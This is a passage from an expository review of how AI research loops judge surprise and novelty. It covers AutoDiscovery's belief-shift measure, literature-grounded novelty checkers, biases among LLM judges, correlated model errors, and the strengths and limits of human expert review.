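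Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per run. They compared it with simpler searches, such as independent proposals, a single long chain of experiments, and a greedy search with C set to 0. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than the alternatives and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. Its lead over the greedy search disappeared with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

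This comparison shows that the search is good at finding surprises, as measured by GPT-4o's change of belief. The search also optimizes for that measure, so the comparison can't show that the surprises are worth finding.

### Whether the results surprise people

Agarwal and colleagues ran the same tree search with four different rewards. One was the measured change in the model's belief. The other three were the shares of "yes" answers when they asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people then rated each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets.

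| What steered the search | Surprise to people | Interest to people | Usefulness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's verdict on surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's verdict on interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's verdict on usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two-thirds of what surprised the model also surprised people, compared with about a tenth of what the model only labeled surprising. This is strong evidence for measuring a model's reaction to results instead of asking it for a verdict. Some of the gap follows from the design, since a hypothesis can shift the model's belief only if the result goes against its expectations, which people often share, while a verdict doesn't have to depend on the result.

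The other two columns are less encouraging, because people found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a system. The result could also mean that rewarding surprise made the hypotheses no more interesting or useful.

The paper describes the raters as domain experts. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey service, and they had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They also rated their own familiarity with each dataset, and the surprise figure stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 at every level of familiarity. The overall figure of 0.67 is higher than all of these, so it can't be a simple average of them. The researchers asked the raters what they believed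 about each hypothesis, but not whether anyone had already published the result.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They make the "simplifying assumption" that the goal is to "expand the knowledge frontier of the model itself", and they expect that frontier to approach the human one quickly as models improve. In Boden's terms, they seek psychological novelty for the model and hope it will increasingly coincide with historical novelty.

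### Surprises that earlier results had already implied

In the original system, what counts as surprising does not change as results accumulate. Suppose the tree records show that young trees near old ones live longer, and this surprises the model. The model next proposes that young trees far from any old tree die sooner. Anyone who remembered the first result would expect the second. But the program asks for the model's initial belief without mentioning earlier results, so the model again starts at 0.25 and revises its belief after seeing the result, and the program counts another surprise.

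Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, note in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that AutoDiscovery keeps its results in the search tree and does not use them to update the model. They still consider it one of the few systems that choose their next action based on what they expect to learn about the data. Several methods described as curious in the field reward a model only for varying its own output.

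Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how much the fixed starting point matters. They call the original measure static and define an updated one, which they call *non-stationary*. Let m be the model's average belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Hypothesis number t counts as a surprise if

|m(after testing t) − m(given the results of hypotheses 1 to t − 1)| ≥ 0.3

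The second term is the model's belief about the new hypothesis after it is given the results of earlier experiments. Giving it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their outcomes, worked better than giving it all of them and cost far less.

The researchers applied both measures to 15 runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, using beliefs elicited from GPT-5-mini. They counted an average of 85.1 surprises per run with the static measure and 31.8 fewer with the updated one, a drop of about 37%. They describe that share of the original surprises as spurious.

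The figure is a net one because earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, by leading the model to expect something that the data then contradicted. Earlier results also didn't necessarily imply every finding that stopped being surprising. If a model's belief starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.75, earlier results need only make the model unsure, raising its starting belief to 0.5, to bring the difference below 0.3. More than half of the surprises depended on the model not knowing the results of its own earlier experiments, but the share that was strictly redundant is harder to determine.

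A check with human experts points to a smaller share. Experts in neuroscience and social science each assessed hypotheses from their field after reading about the five most similar earlier ones. Of the hypotheses that had surprised AutoDiscovery, they considered the earlier results informative for 29.54% (13 of 44) in neuroscience and 25% (8 of 32) in social science. Earlier results can be informative without being enough to predict the new one, so even these percentages may overstate the redundancy. However, the experts could consult only five earlier results, while the model had 25.

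### Changing what the search selects

In the follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rewarding updated surprise instead of static surprise. The searches using the two rewards tested different hypotheses but ended with nearly the same number of updated surprises.

A likely reason is that the reward affects only the choice of branch. Once the program had chosen one, it picked at random from hypotheses that the model had already written for it. If most of those restated an earlier finding, a better reward couldn't help much. The researchers therefore changed how the program picks a hypothesis, in three ways:

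- It skips a hypothesis if reading the earlier results changes the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those results probably give the answer away.
- Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one whose wording is least similar, on average, to its 25 nearest predecessors.
- It discards near-duplicates during the search, where the original system removed them only at the end.

None of these checks makes the others unnecessary. The statement that young trees far from old ones die sooner may look as unusual as the hypothesis it mirrors, so a comparison of wording could miss it, but the test of belief would catch it. A duplicate of an unsurprising hypothesis doesn't change the model's belief, so only the check for duplicates will reliably remove it.

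In runs of 500 hypotheses, the full method produced 30.62% more updated surprises than the original search, or about 41 more per run. Adding only the duplicate check to the original search closed about half of the gap, leaving the full method ahead by 13.37%, or about 21 surprises. Much of the waste therefore came from the proposer repeating hypotheses. With the new selection in place, the kind of surprise the program rewarded again made little difference.

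In these runs, GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses and GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs, so one model no longer did both jobs. But GPT-5-mini's beliefs both helped select the hypotheses and determined the final count of surprises. The paper reports no expert ratings of the additional surprises. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the method may skip hypotheses that deserve a second test with stronger evidence.

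### When the model is surprised by old news

When an experiment uses real data, the model doesn't control the outcome. The dataset also adds information that the model may lack, which raises the limit that the data processing inequality sets on a closed loop. For example, records of street trees can give the system information about trees that no text in its training data mentions. But the records don't show what other researchers have published, so the experiment doesn't help with the problem of prior art.

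Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), which announced a public version of the system, describes a search through breast cancer data that illustrates the difference. The model proposed that tumours with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA have mutations in another gene, TP53, less often than chance would predict. After the analysis, its belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The system flagged this as a strong surprise and kept searching along the same branch. The oncologists working with it found the result striking.

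The pattern is probably real, since *Clinicogenomic Landscape and Function of PIK3CA, AKT1, and PTEN Mutations* reports it in breast cancer too. But it wasn't new. In 2015, *Clinical next generation sequencing to identify actionable aberrations*, a study of patients in a programme of early-stage cancer trials, listed the same pair of genes among its most notable findings (p = 0.00004). It also suggested that the pattern might arise because each mutation dominates in a different subtype of breast cancer. A developer who reported the model's surprise as a discovery would be reporting a false novelty, although the experiment was sound.

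The model's starting beliefs do include many established results. Paulson, Stanton and Reitz's report on the same collaboration, *Revealing What Was Missed*, found that AutoDiscovery reproduced well-known facts, such as the higher frequency of BRAF mutations in younger melanoma patients, and classed them as unsurprising. A belief of 0.50 about PIK3CA and TP53 suggests that the model hadn't learned the 2015 result or didn't use it when answering. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether science has left a question open or the model can't answer it.

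### When the surprise is a mistake

The data determine the outcome only if the analysis is correct, and language models plan the analysis, write the code and summarise the output. Members of the research team checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of the plans valid and about 98% of the programs faithful to the plan. These error rates are low, but errors will be more common among the results that a search for surprises selects.

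Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's expectation is correct for 450 of 500 hypotheses, that 5% of analyses give a wrong answer because of a bug or a chance pattern in the data, and that every result against the model's expectation counts as a surprise. The 50 hypotheses on which the model is wrong produce 47.5 true surprises on average, and the other 450 produce 22.5 false ones, so errors cause 32% of the surprises. This share grows as the model's expectations become more accurate, reaching 72% if the model is right about 490 hypotheses.

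Failures to find an effect need particular care. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the model more often switched from rating a hypothesis as probably true to rating it as probably false than the reverse. If the model predicts a relationship and a small dataset shows none, the program records a surprise, even though the dataset may be too small to reveal one. One of the paper's sample analyses tests for an interaction between education and brain pathology in 80 donors, and the statistical software warns that the variables may overlap too much to separate. An expert should revise their view very little after a result like that. How much the model revises its rating depends on how well it interprets the output, so it can still draw the wrong conclusion at this step.

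### Who chooses the questions

The original AutoDiscovery also uses the model whose surprise it measures to propose the hypotheses, so it can't measure surprise at a hypothesis the model never proposes. Adding data on gas leaks to the street-tree records would make ideas about leaking pipes testable and probably more frequent, but the model would still have to connect the leaks to the trees.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) leaves less of the judging to the language model. The model proposes possible laws behind some data, and statistical methods calculate how well each one is supported and which experiment would be most informative. In simulated tests, this method predicted results better than letting the language model infer them directly. The calculated probabilities cover only the proposed laws, so the method will rank one of them first even if all of them are wrong.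 The paper acknowledges that discovery still depends on the language model suggesting a suitable kind of law.

Even when people give a system no research question, they choose the dataset, which limits the possible questions, as Amayuelas and colleagues point out. They also decide which surprises matter. According to Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery*, the economist Sanchaita Hazra gave AutoDiscovery data on how academics edit abstracts written by AI. The system found that authors with doctorates edited them more heavily than authors with less education, which Hazra hadn't been looking for. Hazra recognised the result as relevant and later confirmed it independently.

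The most detailed account of such work is *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, an August 2026 paper by Majumder, Linak and colleagues. They first ran AutoDiscovery without expert guidance on data from 1,097 patients. It tested 100 hypotheses, at about 19 cents each, and the researchers judged none of the results clinically useful. A cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on 26 of them. A second run, with these comments in the prompt, tested 500 hypotheses.

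The researchers examined the 13 hypotheses in which the model's belief had risen most. They judged the top two not immediately useful and pursued the third, which concerned lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors have thought provokes little immune response. According to the hypothesis, two genes that help restrain immune attack are more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal type. If so, immune cells may already be present in lobular tumours, and drugs that lift the restraint might help.

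A second set of patients showed the same difference. It was statistically significant but small, with median activity of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other. The team also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of healthy breast tissue. This result supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it doesn't compare them with ductal tumours. Earlier studies, including some on the same patient data, had already suggested a stronger immune response in lobular cancer, so the finding extends known work.

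Majumder and colleagues credit the specialist's comments for the improvement between the runs. The comments probably helped, but the second run was also five times as long. If one hypothesis in 500 were useful, a run of 100 would have an 82% chance of containing none, even with the same guidance. In both runs, the model's change of belief only produced a shortlist, and the researchers decided that its third item was worth testing in the laboratory.

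## Whether literature searches, other models or people make the judgement independent

Developers often have to decide what to do with an idea before there is data for an experiment that could correct the model's expectations. They can still get outside evidence by searching the literature, asking another model or asking people. To know whether any of these helps, they first need to know how well a model judges the novelty of ideas that people have already assessed.

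### Six judges and one deleted sentence

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It starts with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A language model picked out the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A researcher checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

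A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers had to meet the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas, each presented as an abstract without its experimental results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 154 more ideas, given only a research area for each and no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each idea was less novel than the human idea they paired it with. These labels are weak because nobody rated the ideas.

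To check the rule, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. These included 25 that the best judge had got wrong, where the rule was most likely to fail. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the machine ideas novel. This is good support for the rule, but it comes from one person, and even with no exceptions in 30 pairs, the rule could still fail for about one pair in ten.

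Six models then judged which idea in each pair was more novel. Each model's answer on each pair was the majority of its six judgements, three with the ideas in each order. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, with ties counted as errors.

| Judge | Two human ideas, detailed prompt | Human and machine idea, detailed prompt | Human and machine idea, short prompt that mentions reviewers | Human and machine idea, short prompt without reviewers |
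|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The detailed prompt defines novelty and warns against giving credit for trivial combinations. The first short prompt says that reviewers for a top conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel. The second short prompt leaves out the reviewers and asks which idea is novel. Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points.

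Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this instability would be a problem even if some of the weak labels were wrong.

Mentioning reviewers changes the observer, much as OMNI's prompt did when it explained what the agent didn't know. The judge has to predict what reviewers concluded, which could make it a better judge of novelty, but the large gains came only when one idea was machine-written. When people wrote both ideas, the short prompt that mentions reviewers changed no judge's accuracy by more than 4 points compared with the detailed prompt. Mentioning reviewers probably helped the judges work out which idea came from a real conference paper. The prompts had the same effects after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to reduce differences in style, but rewriting can't hide differences in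 content.

The scores on two human ideas may also overstate how well the judges assess novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, examined ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 whose reviewers agreed that their novelty was high or low. For 93.5% of the papers in their technical-novelty sample, that rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper. One automated judge's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' novelty scores, but the correlation disappeared when Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers. Sternlicht and colleagues' test used only accepted papers as novel examples and only rejected papers as less novel ones. A judge that could recognise a strong abstract might therefore do well without assessing novelty.

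### What a literature search changes

Without a literature search, a judge has to decide whether an idea is new from what it can recall. A search narrows the question to whether the idea is new compared with a stated set of papers, and other people can check the answer by reading the same papers.

A search that finds a match is more informative than one that finds nothing. If the search finds the forestry institute's trial, anyone can confirm that the soil treatment is old. If it finds nothing, the trial may not exist, or the search may have missed it.

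*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, a program built to judge an idea's novelty against published papers. A language model writes keywords and possible paper titles based on the idea, and the program sends them to Semantic Scholar. It also searches with the full text of the idea, which can find passages that use different keywords. The program then compares embeddings to select the papers most similar to the idea. Next, a language model ranks these by whether they share the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and field of application. Finally, a model compares the idea with the top papers and gives a verdict with reasons.

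The papers come from outside the model, but language models write the queries, rank the results and read them. As with the AI Scientist's search, the queries may miss the forestry trial if the institute used a different term, such as "field inoculation". Even if the search finds the trial, the ranking may drop it or the judge may misread it. Small design choices also affect the judgement. According to Shahid and colleagues, the original AI Scientist counts an idea as novel if its check runs out of rounds before reaching a decision.

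### How much searching helped

Sternlicht and colleagues gave each judge five abstracts of related work per idea. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the search queries, and the search covered only papers from before March 2025, about six months before the conference deadline, to avoid finding early versions of the submissions.

The largest significant improvement in accuracy was less than 16 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on pairs with a machine idea. The short prompt that mentions reviewers had raised the same judge's accuracy by 29 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did not improve on these pairs, and GPT-5.4 did about 5 points worse, which could be due to chance.

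To see how a search could make judgements worse, Sternlicht and colleagues studied ten cases in which GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on a single idea without the abstracts and the wrong one with them. In one, reviewers had praised a new combination of two mathematical methods, but the search found a paper on each method and the judge dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing work. The judge made the opposite error on a machine-written proposal to link taste and smell with images, language and sound. It considered the proposal a broad mixture of known components without the abstracts, but called it novel with them because none of the five papers covered all of it.

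These ten cases were chosen because the search had failed, so they don't show how often searches fail. But they show that a judge can treat five abstracts as if they were the entire literature. The prompt made this more likely by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided. A developer could instead ask the judge to use its own knowledge as well as the papers, but Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test that.

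They also tested a much more thorough search, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search arXiv without limit before judging an idea. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6, given only five abstracts, scored 0.89 at about a tenth of the cost. Unlimited searching therefore doesn't guarantee a good verdict, but because the two judges use different models, we can't tell from this comparison how much the searching contributed.

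Purpose-built checkers did worse than a plain prompt. The next table compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 to judge ideas one at a time. The cost is for judging all 308 ideas in the set that includes machine-generated ones.

| Method | Macro-F1, human ideas only | Macro-F1, human and machine ideas | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt with low reasoning effort and no search | 0.74 | 0.85 | $2.59 |
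| Check from the AI Scientist project | 0.65 | 0.77 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 0.56 | 0.64 | $30.66 |

Part of the Idea Novelty Checker's low score probably comes from a different definition of novelty. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, method or evaluation, or if it combines these in a new way. By that definition, watering street trees at night is novel unless one of the retrieved papers describes it. Sternlicht and colleagues used a much stricter standard, asking whether an idea would be original enough for a leading conference. A checker can therefore apply its own definition correctly and still score poorly on their test.

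### Whether a score responds to earlier work

If a judge really compares an idea with a set of papers, changing the papers should change the idea's score. Liu and Zhai test this without needing people to rate any paper's novelty. They score a paper against a pool of earlier work, add to the pool or remove from it, and score the paper again. For example, adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool should lower its novelty score, while replacing the pool with papers from an unrelated field should raise it.

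Liu and Zhai ran these tests on 100 AI papers for each of ten research tasks. The table below shows how often the score fell, as it should, after each of three kinds of addition. For the last column, they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them across different papers in the pool.

| Method | Exact copy added | Reworded copy added | A quarter of the claims scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
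| Distance to the nearest paper, by embedding | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Density of nearby papers, by embedding | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| NovaScore, which compares claims using a language model | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| The AI Scientist's check (three research tasks only) | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty, a model's rating with related papers in the prompt | 28% | 26% | 24% |

RAG-Novelty, the judge that had agreed so well with the ICLR reviewers, usually gave the same score even when the pool contained the paper it was judging. When Liu and Zhai gave it the related-work summary of a different, randomly chosen paper, its correlation with the reviewers' scores barely changed. A developer who saw only that correlation would conclude that the judge was using the literature.

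A language model can do much better at this when the procedure makes it match individual contributions with individual papers. OpenNovelty, another system in the study, writes an assessment that cites its evidence. It identified every exact copy, at least 96% of reworded copies, and 76 to 78% of cases where the claims were scattered. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. Liu and Zhai tested it on only two research tasks, and the copies were already in the pool, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would search the wider literature.

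The simple embedding methods need little compute and are extremely good at finding copies, which makes them useful for comparing new ideas with an archive. The program calculates the distance between ideas, so the judge's reasoning about why its own idea is different can't change the result. But the result then depends on the embedding. If it places two descriptions of the same idea far apart, such as "soil from old trees" and "field inoculation", the program will treat them as two ideas.

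This weakness appeared in real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. When they added the earlier paper to the pool, the distance to the nearest paper fell in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already nearer. The paper the reviewer named was typically the eighth nearest, so a method that considered the nearest twenty would have included it in more than half of the cases. An embedding can therefore be a good way to choose which papers someone should read, even when it's a poor measure of novelty.

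### What a second model adds

Using a different model as judge should at least remove any bias a model has towards its own work. In Sternlicht and colleagues' main experiment, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed its own ideas. When people had written both ideas in a pair, it picked the one labelled more novel in 74.0% of cases. When it had written the less novel idea itself, it picked the human idea in only 39.6% of cases, declared a tie in 35.1% and preferred its own idea in the remaining 25.3%.

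This looks like self-preference, but the experiment can't isolate it, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 also did much worse on the same machine-generated ideas, which they hadn't written. Separating the effects would require having Sonnet judge equally unoriginal ideas from another model.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the six judges compared ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ideas from Claude Opus 4.5. With the detailed prompt, Sonnet chose the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs, while the other judges chose it in 59 to 66%. With the short prompt that mentions reviewers, Sonnet chose it in 66.9%, more often than any other judge did. Changing the prompt therefore removed whatever bias the 38.3% reflected.

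GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 also judged each other's ideas. GPT-5.4 preferred its own ideas to GPT-5.1's in 64.9% of pairs, and GPT-5.1 preferred GPT-5.4's ideas in 64.3%. If either model had strongly favoured its own ideas, the two figures would have been further apart. This evidence covers one kind of idea and a few models, so it doesn't refute the finding that GPT-5 showed strong self-preference when it checked its own programs.

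A second model may still favour work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine judges to mark exam answers from 39 models without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model, using

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

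All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the exam (51% against 41%).

This can happen even when the judge doesn't recognise that the output came from a related model. If two models have learned the same false claim, one will mark the other's mistake as correct. Likewise, a judge can rate an existing idea as novel if neither model has learned about the prior art.

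Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a developer may therefore find it harder to get an independent opinion by switching provider.

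### Why a panel adds less than it seems to

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each judge overlooks the relevant prior art for 30% of old ideas, and that a loop rejects an idea if any judge finds some. If the judges' mistakes are independent, three of them will all overlook it with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Now suppose that for 25% of old ideas, the prior art is a report that none of the models knows. For the other 75%, each judge independently overlooks it one time in fifteen. Each judge still misses 30% overall, because 0.25 + 0.75/15 = 0.30. But the probability that all three miss it is

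0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)³ = 0.2502

Three judges would therefore reduce the share of old ideas wrongly judged novel from 30% to 25%, not to 3%. Even a hundred judges wouldn't get it below 25%, but a search that found the obscure reports would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss for a panel of nine models from seven developers. They judged whether one statement followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth about

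k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. However many judges join the panel, the value can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, if the correlation stays the same.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, so unanimity was weaker evidence than it appeared. Using models from several developers helped little, because two models from different companies were nearly as correlated as two from the same one. The panel judged inference, and the correlation could be higher or lower for judgements of novelty. A developer would have to measure it on ideas already known to be novel or not.

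Different models may also propose similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average embedding similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

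Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these numbers show. Answers to the same request will be somewhat similar because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found rivers in 80.5% of the metaphors from 15 newer models, but the models produced many rare alternatives too. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

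Neither study had a comparison group of human answers, so neither shows whether models are more alike than people. For a research loop, the rare alternatives matter most, since a developer may be able to bring them out with better prompts before paying for more models. The similarity figures also suggest that an archiving program that discarded every idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one would often discard ideas that are really different.

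### What people add, and what they cost

Research has to be new to a community of people, so people are the natural judges of its novelty. An expert can also know things that no model has read, such as an unpublished trial or a method that colleagues tried and abandoned. Comparisons with human judgment have often revealed problems in models' verdicts. In RQ-Bench, experts usually preferred the published research questions that model judges had rated as more obvious. In AutoDiscovery, about a third of the results that surprised the model didn't surprise people.

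Expert judgment is slow. The professor in Sternlicht and colleagues' study spent about five hours on 30 pairs, so in practice people can review only a sample or a shortlist of what a loop produces.

Experts also disagree. Shahid and colleagues had two members of their own team rate 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, with a list of relevant papers for each. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because they drew on knowledge beyond the listed papers. In a second round, they used only the listed papers and chose between two categories, and agreement rose slightly to 0.68.

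The stricter instructions that produced this small gain also excluded outside knowledge, which is one of the main reasons to ask an expert. Even with these instructions, in four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of the experts had missed a detail in a paper.

Human reviewers who rate novelty without looking for sources can miss a close match, as they did with the "resonance graph" proposal. Their ratings also mix novelty with quality, as Liu and Zhai found. A developer will probably learn more by asking an expert to name the closest earlier work and explain the difference than by asking for a score out of 10. Other people can then check the answer, and any disagreement will be about something specific.

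People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the inference questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable, but it is about twice the figure for the nine models. A few experts trained in different fields could therefore add more than a larger number of similar models.

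People find it hardest to judge ideas they can't yet follow. A botanist in 1880 might have rejected the soil treatment for much the same reason as a model trained on that botanist's books. Sternlicht and colleagues' test can't show how judges handle such ideas, because it includes only papers whose originality reviewers broadly agreed on. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes the ideas on which an independent judge would be most valuable.

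### Waiting to see what a field takes up

Waiting to see how a field responds gives people time to understand an idea. If other researchers test the soil treatment, build on it and change how they plant trees, the idea has passed a test that neither the proposer nor a single panel of experts controlled. Thousands of readers are also more likely than a few reviewers to include someone who remembers the forestry institute's trial.

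But uptake mainly shows that people found an idea useful. Every city in the country could adopt the treatment, and it would still be a false novelty if the institute had published it first and nobody had noticed. Liu and Zhai warn that citation counts mix novelty with impact in this way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people may ignore a new idea if it appears in an obscure place or needs equipment that nobody has. A loop that produces thousands of ideas makes this more likely, since most of them will never be read.

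Uptake also takes years, which is too slow for a loop where ideas must be judged in seconds. Once a field has absorbed a paper's ideas, the paper should look less novel beside later work than beside earlier work. Liu and Zhai used this as a quicker proxy for uptake, comparing each paper with a set of papers published after it and an equally large set published just before it.

None of the eight scoring systems passed this test reliably, even for papers that some of the later work had cited. The distance to the nearest paper tended to be slightly greater in the later set, so papers looked more novel after the field had had time to absorb them. Liu and Zhai suspect that the systems were responding to when papers were written rather than to their content. A field's vocabulary changes over time, so a measure that depends on wording will rate an old idea as new once people describe it in different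 words.
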